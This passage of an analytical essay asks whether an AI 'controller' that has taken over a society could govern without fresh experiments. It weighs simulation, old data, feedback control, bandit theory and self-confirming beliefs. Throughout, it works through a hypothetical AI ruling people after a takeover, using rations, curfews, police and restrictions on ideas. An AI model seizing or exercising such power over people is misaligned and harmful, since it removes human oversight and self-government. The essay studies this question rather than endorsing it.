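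Waymo's record is now much longer. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports company figures of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American car insurers' research institute, also found a lower rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that a comparison with average drivers, some of them distracted or in old cars, mostly shows the value of automatic braking. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures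 en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes, the rarest kind, separately.

This is good evidence that simulation combined with a lot of real driving works, but it doesn't show that simulation can replace the driving. Waymo adds about 50 million real miles every quarter, and it starts in a new city by having human drivers map the streets. It opened a freeway service, but *Data*, an Arizona news report, says the company paused it in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars operate around construction sites. Presumably its simulations had not resolved this problem beforehand.

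In February 2026 Waymo also announced a generative world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can simulate camera images and laser readings of scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Genie was trained on a wide range of videos, so Waymo can draw on footage that no car recorded. This should work best for new combinations of familiar things, such as elephants and roads, and it helps less with failures that nobody has thought to simulate.

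### Choices that nobody has made yet

Lee's argument concerns data that are hard to collect, but Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that some data do not exist until people make choices. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that competition uncovers facts nobody would otherwise know. On this view, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not determine whether a new product is worth making before customers have had the chance to buy it, because that information does not yet exist. Reed admits that this part of his case is speculative. He compares the problem to the board game Twilight Imperium, which he plans for weeks in advance, though his model of the game is almost useless five minutes into a twelve-hour match.

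But a choice that nobody has made may still be predictable from preferences that people already have. McFadden forecast BART's share of commuters almost exactly before anyone had ridden it, though he had some luck. Suppose ten people would pay at most 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 dollars for a new kind of bread. Anyone who knew these limits could say that seven of them would buy it at 4 dollars, even before it had been baked.

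Reed could answer that people often have no fixed limit until they are in the shop, and that they look at what others are buying. Such copying can make sales unpredictable even to a forecaster who knows exactly how everyone decides. Suppose two new breads start with one customer each, and every later customer buys the same bread as an earlier customer met at random. Mathematicians have proved that in this process, called a Pólya urn, the first bread's eventual market share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Even a simulation with perfect copies of the customers could not predict that share unless it also reproduced every chance meeting. But the uncertainty falls quickly once sales begin. If the breads are level after a hundred customers, the standard deviation of the final share is only about 5 percentage points.

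To the extent that Reed is right, a controller would have to keep observing people, but it might not have to run randomised experiments. Reed is criticising the idea of an AI that improves itself in an isolated data centre. A controller would be involved in most of what people did, so it would receive new data as soon as they existed. But it would still learn nothing about choices it did not allow. If it rationed one kind of bread and banned the sale of another, no one would find out whether people wanted the banned kind. This problem was much of Hayek's case against central planning.

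### Limits on any forecaster

Some events may be unpredictable for any forecaster. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from figures rounded to three decimal places, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow roughly exponentially:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/d)

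where d is the time an error takes to double. If d is two days, an error of 0.1 degrees grows to 3.2 degrees in ten days. Measuring ten times as accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. Lorenz argued in 1969 that in a system like the atmosphere even perfect instruments might not extend it indefinitely, because errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest. If one improvement in measurement adds four days, the next two and the next one, all the improvements together never add more than eight.

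Chaotic systems can still have predictable averages, which weakens chaos as an objection to the replacement claim. Forecasters can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though they cannot predict the temperature on a given day next year. Similarly, a controller might know that rations lower unrest by four points on average without ever knowing which district would riot on Tuesday. A field experiment would not help it predict that riot either. The difficulty is greater for events that happen once and change everything afterwards, such as the rumour that starts a revolution in Kuran's model, because an average is little help in predicting a single case.

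The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people will come to know, and nobody can predict that by scientific methods. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

Popper's argument works against forecasts of one's own discoveries, but it is much weaker against forecasts of other people's. A mathematics teacher can predict what pupils will work out next year, and a superintelligence might be able to predict human discoveries in the same way. It could not predict its own this way, and Popper explicitly applied his argument to calculating machines. If a superintelligence were the controller, its discoveries would drive much of what happened, so the faster it learned, the sooner its long-range forecasts would go out of date.

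### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Forecasting is also difficult when people react to the forecast. Suppose a controller publishes a forecast that F per cent of workers will join a strike, and R(F) per cent join after seeing it. The forecast comes true if R(F) = F. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes turnout jump. The difference R(F) − F is at least zero when F is 0, because turnout can't be negative, and at most zero when F is 100, because turnout can't exceed 100 per cent. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some F from 0 to 100, and that forecast comes true.

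For example, suppose 60% would strike if the forecast were 50, and each extra point in the forecast persuades another 0.5% of workers to stay at work because they expect the strike to succeed without them. Then

R(F) = 60 − 0.5(F − 50)

If the forecast were that 60% of workers would strike, only 55% would, but a forecast of about 56.7% would be correct. If workers prefer to join a large strike, either a forecast of 5% or one of 90% might come true, and choosing between them would be a political decision. If everyone strikes when the forecast is below 50% and nobody does otherwise, R is not continuous and no public forecast is correct.

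To calculate the right forecast, the controller has to know R, including how people would respond to forecasts it has never published. Publishing a forecast is an action, so learning R raises the same problems as learning the effect of rations. If similar strikes kept happening, the controller could find the right forecast by using each result as its next forecast. In the example, it would publish 60, 55, 57.5, 56.25 and so on, approaching 56.7. But if each extra point kept 1.5% of workers at work, these forecasts would swing further and further from the correct value of 54, and the controller would have to adjust them in smaller steps. It could also keep its forecasts secret, but people would often guess them from its actions, such as sending extra police to a district.

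### Steering by results

Adjusting after each result can also make forecasts unnecessary. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast or a model of the house. It turns the heating up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm, even if someone has left a window open. A controller could handle many surprises the same way, including ones whose causes it had never imagined. This greatly weakens the argument from novelty, because feedback requires fresh observations but not random assignment.

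Suppose that each week the controller adds a tenth of a ration for every point by which unrest exceeds its target, and removes a tenth for every point below. If a full ration changes unrest by b points, then

next week's gap = (1 + 0.1b) × this week's gap

With b = −4, the gap shrinks by 40% a week, so a surprise that raises unrest by 4 points leaves a gap of 2.4 points after one week and less than 1 after three. The controller can close the gap without knowing b, because the gap closes for any value of b between −20 and 0, although slowly near 0 and with swings back and forth near −20.

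The calculation assumes that rations take effect within a week. If they took a month, the controller would keep adding food in the meantime and overshoot. Feedback also works only when there is time to correct mistakes, and a revolution might not leave enough. And it shows only how much of a chosen tool to use, so the controller would not learn from it whether heating fuel would work better than food.

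Feedback also works only if the controller has the sign of b right. If rations marked people as collaborators and b were +2, the gap would grow by 20% a week, and the controller would respond to each increase by sending more food. The sign can be hard to tell from the controller's records, which made helpful rations look harmful in the original example. Good regulation can also hide the effect completely, as it did when rations exactly cancelled the unrest that tension added.

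Past evidence makes it fairly safe to assume the sign of the effect for food, but much less so for a tool that nobody has used or one that works through a new mechanism. Engineers often solve this problem by adding small random changes to the controls and measuring the response. The controller could toss a coin for each tense district and send it either a tenth more food than usual or a tenth less. If b is −4 and the effect is proportional to the change in food, unrest in the two groups would differ by 0.8 points. With the same scatter of 3 points, about 113 districts in each group would give a standard error of 0.4, which is probably enough to show that food helps. The controller would be creating new exogenous variation, contrary to the replacement claim, but no district would lose more than a tenth of its rations.

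## How data gathered before control lose their value

The controller's decisions did not influence data gathered before the takeover, which gives those data an advantage over its later records. But prior data describe people as they were then. Later records describe people as they are now, though the controller's rule shapes those records, so they may not show what its actions do. The fifth premise of the replacement claim is that prior data stay current despite their age. How long they stay current depends on how fast the effects of actions change.

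### An effect that drifts

Suppose old trials put the effect of rations at b = −4 with a variance of 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The true effect then changes a little each year as people's diets, habits and grievances change. Each year's change is random, has a variance of 0.04, and is unrelated to the changes before it. Statisticians call this a random walk. The variances add up, so after n years without informative data

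variance = 0.04 + 0.04n

After ten years the variance is 0.44. The controller's best estimate is still −4, but the standard deviation has grown from 0.2 to 0.66.

Whether that matters depends on the decision. The old estimate is still good enough if rations need to lower unrest by only 1 point to be worth their cost. If they need to lower it by at least 3.5 points, the chance that they fall short rises from under 1% at the takeover to about 23% ten years later.

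Better analysis of the archive would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from changes after the archive ends. Even if a superintelligence could work out the exact effect on the day it took power, the standard deviation after ten years would be 0.63 (a variance of 0.40) instead of 0.66.

Now suppose the controller runs a trial every year. With unrest scattered by 3 points as before, a lottery with about 113 tense districts in each group estimates b with a sampling variance of 0.16. Let P be the variance just after a trial, q the yearly drift variance and r the trial's sampling variance. By the time of the next trial, drift has raised the variance to P + q. Independent estimates combine by adding the reciprocals of their variances, so the variance after the new trial is given by

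1/P(new) = 1/(P + q) + 1/r

In the steady state, each trial removes exactly as much uncertainty as a year of drift adds, and P(new) equals P. The equation then becomes P² + qP − qr = 0, and its positive solution is

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

With q = 0.04 and r = 0.16, the variance settles at about 0.062 (a standard deviation of 0.25), whatever its starting value.

Smaller or less frequent trials would also remove much of the uncertainty. Repeating the original forty-district lottery every year would hold the standard deviation at about 0.41. Running the large trial only once a decade would lower it to about 0.35 each time, but it would climb to 0.72 before the next trial.

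The controller's ordinary records also help, because they show the current value of a + b, the combined effect of tension and rations. Suppose old data gave equally precise estimates of a and b, and both have since drifted independently at the same rate. After ten years, knowing the sum halves the variance of b, from 0.44 to 0.22. But if a rises by a point while b falls by a point, the sum stays the same and the records show no change.

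### Slow or predictable drift

The case for fresh trials is much weaker if effects change slowly. With drift a hundred times slower (q = 0.0004), ten years add only 0.004 to the variance, and the old estimate would take a thousand years to become as uncertain as it did in ten years at the faster rate. The vaccine dose a child needs may change this slowly, but the effect of a slogan probably changes faster.

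Drift can also be fast but predictable. For example, rations may matter less when bread is cheap, and changes in its price may account for three quarters of the yearly drift variance. A controller that tracked the price could adjust its estimate, leaving a drift variance of 0.01 a year. Or the effect may tend to return to a known long-run average. If a fifth of any deviation disappears each year, the variance cannot exceed q / (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.11, however long the controller goes without a trial.

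| Ten years after the takeover | Variance of b | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Current records reveal a + b | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Forty-district lottery every year | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Bread prices explain three quarters of the drift | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Effect returns toward a known average | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Large trial every year | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Drift a hundred times slower, no trials | 0.04 | 0.21 |

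Statisticians have developed tools for predicting how effects change over time. *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation* (2025) separates changes in an effect that come from a changing mix of patients from changes in how well the treatment works. A controller could correct for the changing mix with a census and a transport formula. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses a large store of completed online experiments to predict how the effect in a new experiment will develop, but it still needs early results from that experiment.

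A controller would also have to know that bread prices, or any other variables it relied on, still had the same influence as before. It would have learned that influence from past variation, and those data become outdated like the rest of the archive. New rules can suddenly break such a relationship, as Lucas argued, and a random walk with small steps does not include such jumps.

### A lower bound for changing environments

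Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, prove a limit that covers many patterns of change, including jumps. Their learner repeatedly picks one of K options, such as food, heating fuel or cash, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees the reward from the option it picked and learns nothing about the others. The average reward of each option can change at any time, but the changes over T rounds may add up to no more than a budget V, counting only the option that changes most in each round. Regret is the average reward that the learner loses in total, compared with someone who always knows which option is currently best. For V between 1/K and T/K, every learner's worst-case regret is at least

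C × (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on K, V or T.

The proof constructs a world that is hard for every learner. For example, with two options, 1,000 rounds and a budget of 1, it divides the rounds into ten blocks of 100. In each block, one option gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and a coin toss before the block decides which is which. A learner that tries each option fifty times ends the block with a standard error of 0.1 on the difference between them, which is as large as the difference itself. The next coin toss then makes its data worthless while it is still unsure which option was better. A learner that guessed would lose about 5 rewards per block, or 50 in all, compared with always choosing the better option, and even the best learner would lose a substantial share of that. The blocks are 100 rounds long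 because longer ones would give the learner time to find the better option, and shorter ones with the same gap would exceed the budget.

More intelligence can't remove this limit, because the theorem covers every method of choosing based on past choices and rewards, however much computation it uses. No such method has information about the latest coin toss. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, V and the regret both grow in proportion to T, so the learner keeps losing reward indefinitely. The minimum regret per round varies with the cube root of the rate of change, so it falls by about half if the world changes eight times more slowly.

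Besbes and colleagues also give a strategy that comes close to the limit. It tries every option from time to time and discards everything it has learned at regular intervals. Older observations reduce the effect of chance but may describe rewards that no longer exist, so a good learner in a changing world has to keep data for only a limited time.

The bound applies whether or not a learner experiments, so it doesn't prove by itself that a controller must experiment. The reason to keep experimenting is that a learner that stops can do far worse. Suppose heating fuel used to be 0.1 worse than food and is now 0.1 better. A controller that never tries fuel again loses 0.1 in every later round, even though their relative value changed by only 0.2.

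Some of the theorem's assumptions might not apply to a controller. Real changes are often less random than coin tosses. If rewards change only a known, fixed number of times, some strategies have regret that grows with √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000. A controller might also have a simulator that reveals the rewards the other options would have given, but it would have to know that the simulator was still accurate after the changes.

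Old data can lose their value even when measurement is perfect. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves lower bounds on lost reward using examples in which rewards aren't random. An option that used to give slightly less reward than the best one may have improved since the learner last tried it, and even a learner with perfect sensors has to try it again to find out. The paper also derives a lower bound on the loss from adapting when the learner doesn't know how much change to expect.

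The theorem also assumes that the learner can't affect how fast the rewards change, but a controller could. If it restricted migration, new products and new ideas, people would change less and its old data would stay useful for longer. It would then need fewer experiments, but the restrictions might be much worse for the people it governed than an occasional ration lottery.

### How quickly findings about people go out of date

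The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding will still hold when someone later applies it. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), he argues that new circumstances keep appearing for which old studies have no data. For example, censorship used to give governments favourable news coverage, but this stopped working once enough people had camera phones and internet access. No study from before smartphones could have measured how they would change the effect of censorship. Rule by an AI would also be a new circumstance for which earlier studies have no data.

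Munger thinks the rapid decay of social knowledge is a severe problem mainly for research on online behaviour, and that most questions in social science have more pressing sources of error. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he calls experiments run on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and published in 2023 "already historical", because Instagram had by then moved to a heavily algorithmic feed.

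Munger also reports an encouraging result from Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, who used 166 censuses from different countries and years to study how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. Models based on more than fifty of the censuses could generally predict the effect in other countries and years without bias, although individual predictions had large errors that more data did not fix. Munger points out that a strictly enforced two-child policy would reduce the effect to zero, whatever the earlier censuses showed.

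Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) reply in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* that much of this change is less mysterious than Munger suggests, because people are adapting to incentives that researchers can study. When American authorities published death rates from surgery, hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier patients, and sicker patients seem to have done worse as a result. Someone who considered the hospitals' incentives could have predicted this. A superintelligence might be very good at such reasoning, which supports the replacement claim.

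Researchers have run comparable experiments on hiring for an unusually long time. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) combines 85 field audits from 1976 to 2020, in which researchers sent employers a total of 361,645 job applications to test for bias against men or women. In jobs associated with men or with neither sex, the bias against women disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed from 2009. In jobs associated with women, the bias against men stayed about the same throughout.

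A single rate of drift would describe neither result well. A controller with audits from the 1980s would have had a good estimate of one bias and the wrong sign for the other, and it could not clearly have determined from the older data which was which. In *On the trajectory of discrimination*, 312 scientists and 499 members of the public also predicted the pattern. They expected the bias against women to shrink but overestimated how much would remain, and they did not expect the bias against men to persist. A better forecaster might have done better, but the experts misjudged the size of the social change even though they knew its direction.

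Sudden disruption seems to change the size of effects more than their direction. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test temporal validity by rerunning earlier survey experiments, including one first published in 1950. According to Peyton (2020), the effects kept their signs and statistical significance but were smaller. Some of the shrinkage may have nothing to do with time, because journals tend to publish estimates that chance has made too large. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports a similar view from an industry workshop about effects that develop as an experiment continues. Participants agreed that these effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, though their size can shift enough to change a decision. This is the practitioners' shared judgment rather than a measurement. If it is right, old data should often be good enough for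 deciding whether to act, but less reliable for choosing between two actions that both work.

### Updating old trials with new ones

*TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions needed to apply a trial's result at a later date. Without an assumption that links different treatments, the current effect could take any value. Assuming a limit on how fast outcomes change helps only a little. If average outcomes under each treatment can move by at most L a year, the width of the range of possible effects is at least 2L times the number of years since the last trial. With L = 0.2 points, the range is at least 4 points wide ten years after the last ration trial.

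The problem becomes much easier if all effects change by the same factor over time. Suppose that before the takeover, rations reduced unrest by 4 points and curfews reduced it by 3, and that a new trial finds curfews now reduce it by only 1.5. Curfews have lost half their effect, so rations should now reduce unrest by 2 points. The controller would still need new variation in policy, but one trial could update all the old results.

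Parikh and colleagues also describe a method that compares levels of the outcome instead of effects, so the trial doesn't have to be repeated. A controller that wanted to avoid experiments would prefer this method. If unrest in tense districts with rations was 8 before the takeover and is 6 now, then by this method everything has shrunk by a quarter and b is −3. But unrest would also be 6 if tension now added 8 points instead of 10 and rations still took away 4.

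One study used Upworthy's old headline experiments to test two methods, one based on repeated trials and the other on levels, for carrying two results from early 2014 through the rest of the year. For one pair of headline types, the repeated-trials estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the true monthly effects, while the levels estimates had a correlation of −0.12. For the other pair, neither method worked well. The levels method had smaller errors, but its estimates hardly changed from month to month, and the repeated-trials estimates moved in the wrong direction. In both cases the levels method's reported margins of error were about a third as wide, so a controller that judged methods by their apparent precision would have chosen it both times.

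The same archive gives a rough idea of how fast online behavior changes. From one month to the next, the share of visitors who clicked on comparable control headlines typically moved by about 15% of its average. Some of that movement may reflect differences between the headlines, and a change in click rates doesn't necessarily mean that the effect of changing a headline has also changed. Still, a ten-year-old archive of clicks would clearly need updating.

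### The American nuclear stockpile

The United States has already replaced full-scale nuclear tests with old data and simulation. It carried out its last explosive test in September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have judged whether the weapons still work using records of earlier tests, computer simulations and laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

Several things made this possible. The archive held data from more than a thousand past tests. The physics was well understood, so the laboratories could write known laws into their simulations and check the results against the archive. The government also kept the weapons close to designs it had already tested. Officials proposed a new warhead meant to be simpler and more reliable, but Congress refused to fund it in 2008, and the programme ended soon afterwards. The laboratories also kept measuring the parts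 with instruments such as powerful lasers and X-ray machines.

Those measurements were necessary because the weapons kept ageing. Explosives degrade chemically, electronic components wear out, and radioactive materials decay. Tests from before 1992 could not fully show how the same parts would behave decades later, so the laboratories had to examine old materials and feed the results into their simulations. In the drift model's terms, they kept the uncertainty down by collecting new data every year.

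The case is good evidence that simulation can replace a full-scale trial when experiments on the parts continue, but much weaker evidence that a capable controller needs no new experiments. Nobody has checked the laboratories' conclusions with a nuclear explosion, so their success consists of predicting smaller experiments correctly and finding no sign of serious trouble.

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear weapons tests. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian report based on the news agency AFP, quotes the American official Christopher Yeaw as saying in February 2026 that the country would return to testing on an equal basis with others, but that this did not mean huge explosions in the atmosphere. American officials accuse Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, which both countries deny. The Center for Strategic and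 International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no convincing evidence for the alleged Chinese test that Yeaw described, and the head of the international test-ban organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with one.

Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno told senators in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026). On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) describes this as an experiment to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, and Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects it to the allegations about China.

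The officials publicly argue for testing mostly by pointing to what rivals may be doing, so the dispute is weak evidence that simulation has failed. The main argument against testing also suggests that the old test data are valuable. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports specialists' view that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. That chance would matter less if those countries could learn as much from simulation alone.

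### How a society differs from a stockpile

People can change their behaviour when they are watched or hear about a new policy, whereas a warhead's materials follow the same physical laws as in 1992, when the United States last conducted a nuclear test. Without comparably reliable laws of human behaviour, a controller couldn't learn what would happen in a city by testing a few residents in a laboratory.

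The government could keep its weapons close to tested designs because it decided what to build. But people have children, form new groups and invent things whether or not anyone has data on the results. And while the government needed to know whether its weapons still worked, a controller would want to know far more about people. It might need to know the effects of thousands of policies, and each effect could change at its own rate.

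In other respects the controller would have an easier task. It would see society operating every day and could correct many small mistakes as they appeared, whereas nobody sees a warhead explode in normal use. A social trial can also be small, cheap and reversible. The United States accepted the difficulty of working without nuclear explosions because testing was dangerous and politically damaging. A controller that could check whether rations still worked by varying them slightly in a few hundred districts would have much less reason to rely on old data.

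## Whether a controller would notice that its model is wrong

Small trials like these help only if the controller runs them, and it may see little reason to check a model whose forecasts keep coming true. The sixth premise of the replacement claim is that the controller would notice its errors. It would notice many of them quickly, because most wrong models make wrong forecasts. An error like assuming that b is −1 is harder to notice, because the controller keeps sending rations and sees the results it expected.

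### A price that confirms itself

Suppose a seller has a product that costs nothing to make. At a price of p dollars it sells 10 − p units a day, so its revenue is p(10 − p). The best price is 5 dollars, which brings in 25 dollars a day. But from experience with another product, the seller believes that demand is 16 − 4p. If that were true, the best price would be 2 dollars, so the seller charges 2 dollars and expects to sell 8 units a day. True demand at that price is also 8, so its forecasts are always right and it keeps earning 16 dollars a day indefinitely.

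| Price | Sales the seller expects | Actual sales | Revenue the seller expects | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

A single day at 3 dollars would expose the error, because the seller would sell 7 units instead of the 4 it expects. But the seller expects that day to reduce revenue by 4 dollars, when it would really increase it by 5, so the error also makes the trial that would correct it look too expensive. If demand also varied from day to day, the seller would need to try each price on several days, chosen at random.

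The same thing can happen at any price between 0 and 10 dollars. For example, a seller who believes that demand is 4 − p/4 charges 8 dollars, sells 2 units as expected, and also earns 16 dollars.

Economists call such a situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as one in which each player in a game does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

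Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, contrast these errors with the ones that worried Lucas. A government that acts on a false belief will see the policy fail if it adopts a bad one, but gets no new evidence if it rejects a good one. In their example, a government taxes heavily because it thinks lower taxes would not increase investment. The taxes discourage investment, so differences in income come mostly from luck, which makes heavy taxes look fair.

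Laboratory games suggest that such errors can cause large losses. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders lost money by knowingly rejecting offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much because they didn't know which other offers would succeed. However, the players usually had only about ten rounds to learn, and a controller would have far longer.

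Real governments do sometimes correct a mistaken model. One explanation of high American inflation was that policymakers wrongly believed low inflation would bring high unemployment, and so never tried it. According to Fudenberg and Levine, Thomas Sargent and two colleagues argued that a fixed error of this kind doesn't explain why inflation accelerated in the 1970s or why it fell in the 1980s. A model in which policymakers gradually corrected their beliefs as data accumulated explained both changes better.

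### Learning that stops too early

The seller never revised its belief because nothing contradicted it. A controller that re-estimates its model after every result can also get stuck. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study a decision maker who sets a control x and sees

y = θx + noise

where θ is the unknown effect of the control. After each round the decision maker estimates θ from all the data so far, then chooses x as if the estimate were exact. In their simulation the true θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and x is the estimate minus 1.

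If early bad luck pushes the estimate close to 1, x falls close to zero and the results become almost pure noise. The estimate then hardly moves, so x stays near zero. This happened in about 20% of 2,000 runs, and those runs were still stuck after 30,000 rounds. Similarly, if a few unlucky weeks made heating fuel look useless, a controller could cut fuel deliveries to almost nothing and then get almost no evidence about fuel.

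Keskin and Zeevi also let the true effect rise and fall over time, and about as many runs got stuck. When the action x is near zero, a change in the effect θ barely affects the results. Small changes in x help, and so does basing each estimate on only a limited stretch of recent data. A decision maker in this setting can learn more that way than by using all its past data, presumably because the estimates keep changing, which changes the actions too.

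These decision makers ignored the value of learning, but taking it into account doesn't always prevent the problem. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) showed that a seller choosing among a few prices may never find the best one, even with the best possible long-run strategy. After enough bad luck with the better price, another try costs more than the seller expects to gain. McLennan's *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (1984) found that this failure, which economists call incomplete learning, can also happen when the seller can choose any price in a range.

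How often a learner misses a better policy depends on its patience. Fudenberg and Levine simulate a choice between a new policy that succeeds three times in four and an existing policy that is as good as one that succeeds half the time. A learner that starts out as if it had seen the new policy succeed once and fail three times never tries it, even if it values next year's results at 90% of this year's. A less pessimistic learner, which starts as if it had seen two successes and three failures, does try it. If the policy really succeeds 95% of the time, this learner gets nearly all the benefit.

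A controller that expected to rule for centuries might be much more patient than this. Loertscher and McLennan (2020) note in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* that very patient decision makers generally avoid actions that reveal almost nothing. Patience helps by making them experiment, so it is a reason to trust the controller's competence but doesn't support the claim that simulation and prior data could replace experiments. Fudenberg and Levine also point out that even extremely patient players can keep false beliefs about situations two or more steps away from what normally happens. A controller might learn what people do when rations stop, but not what they would do if it then sent police against the protests, because it would seldom reach that second step.

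### Doubt and rival models

A controller could allow for errors in its model by giving some probability to alternatives. This works in the pricing example. A seller that gives 10% probability to the true demand curve and 90% to the wrong one charges about $2.08. It sells about 7.92 units a day, while the wrong curve predicts 7.68. As these small differences add up, the seller gives more probability to the true curve, raises its price and learns faster.

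But a controller can also doubt its model and still choose actions that don't test it. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) considers a seller who is unsure which of two curves gives the chance that a customer buys at price p, 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. If the seller thinks the second curve is twice as likely, it maximises its expected revenue by charging exactly 1. Both curves give a one-half chance of a sale at that price, so the seller learns nothing about which is true. It loses about 8% of the best possible revenue if the first curve is true, or 6% if the second is.

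Beliefs can drift into such a trap because learning slows near it. In Loertscher and McLennan's illustration, one result might halve the distance between the current belief and the trap, and another increase it by half. After one of each, the distance is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was.

Harrison and colleagues show that a seller can solve this problem by never charging a price at which the two curves give nearly the same prediction. The seller then learns exponentially fast which curve is correct. Its total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the correct curve from the start, stays below a fixed limit however long it trades. This result assumes the seller knows that one of the two curves is correct, but a controller's models could all be wrong.

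Some kinds of caution make mistakes harder to discover. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) argue that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, discourages experimentation and makes decision makers more likely to get stuck with their current policy. Suppose our seller thinks that a price of 3 dollars could sell either 4 units or 7. If it gives the two equal weight, it expects revenue of 16.50 dollars and tries the price. If it plans for the worst case, it expects 12 dollars and keeps its price at 2. Safety engineers might well want a controller to plan for the worst case, which would make it less likely to discover that its current policy was a mistake.

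A controller can find gaps in its knowledge by comparing rival models' forecasts for actions it isn't taking. The curves 10 − p and 16 − 4p agree at the current price of 2, so their agreement there is no evidence for either. At a price of 3 they differ by 3 units, so a test at that price could help distinguish them. This method would give a superintelligence a real advantage, because it could build thousands of models and search for the actions on which they disagree most. The method fails where every model shares a mistake, such as the assumption that rations affect unrest only through hunger.

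Disagreement between models identifies a useful test, but the controller still has to run the test to get the result. *Which Misspecifications Persist* shows that a settled belief persists against any new model that doesn't explain the existing data better. The seller's false curve meets this condition at a price of 2, where the true curve explains the data no better. But if some people act on a new model, others can learn from the resulting data how to do better. A controller could use a rival model to run a few districts, and if it chose those districts at random, it would be running a field experiment.

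Fudenberg and Levine accept that a policymaker who knows what other people want can often use theory to correct a false belief without a trial. But structural models based on such knowledge are less reliable under a new ruler.

### Learning from accidents

Even a controller that never experimented would not carry out its policies perfectly. Trucks break down, snow closes roads, and a new programme reaches some districts before others. If these accidents are unrelated to unrest, they work like random assignment.

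Suppose there are 400 tense districts and engine trouble stops one ration delivery in a hundred each week. After five weeks, about 20 deliveries have failed. Unrest in the affected districts averages about 12 in the week without food, with a standard error of about 0.67 if the weeks are independent. A controller that believed b = −1 would have forecast 9. The gap is more than four standard errors, which would give the controller good reason to doubt its model. In the pricing example, the seller would have had similar evidence if a clerk had once typed 3 instead of 2.

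Not every accident is informative. A flood that stops the food trucks may also destroy homes, and thieves may rob more trucks in tense districts. A staggered rollout gives a fair comparison if it follows alphabetical order, but not if it begins with the tensest districts, because tension then affects who gets food first. Weather changes that make people tense without altering who gets food provide no information about the effect of rations.

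Even when an accident happens at random, it can mislead a controller if its effects depend on what happens elsewhere. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one refuses, and the investor puts all its money into the other. The records therefore show that refusing brings a country nothing, while granting a monopoly produces a total benefit of a little over 3 for the country and the investor. If both refused at once, the investor would still invest in both, and the total benefit would be 4 per country. Likewise, a missed delivery in one district may cause little trouble because people borrow food from the next district, which they couldn't do if rations stopped everywhere.

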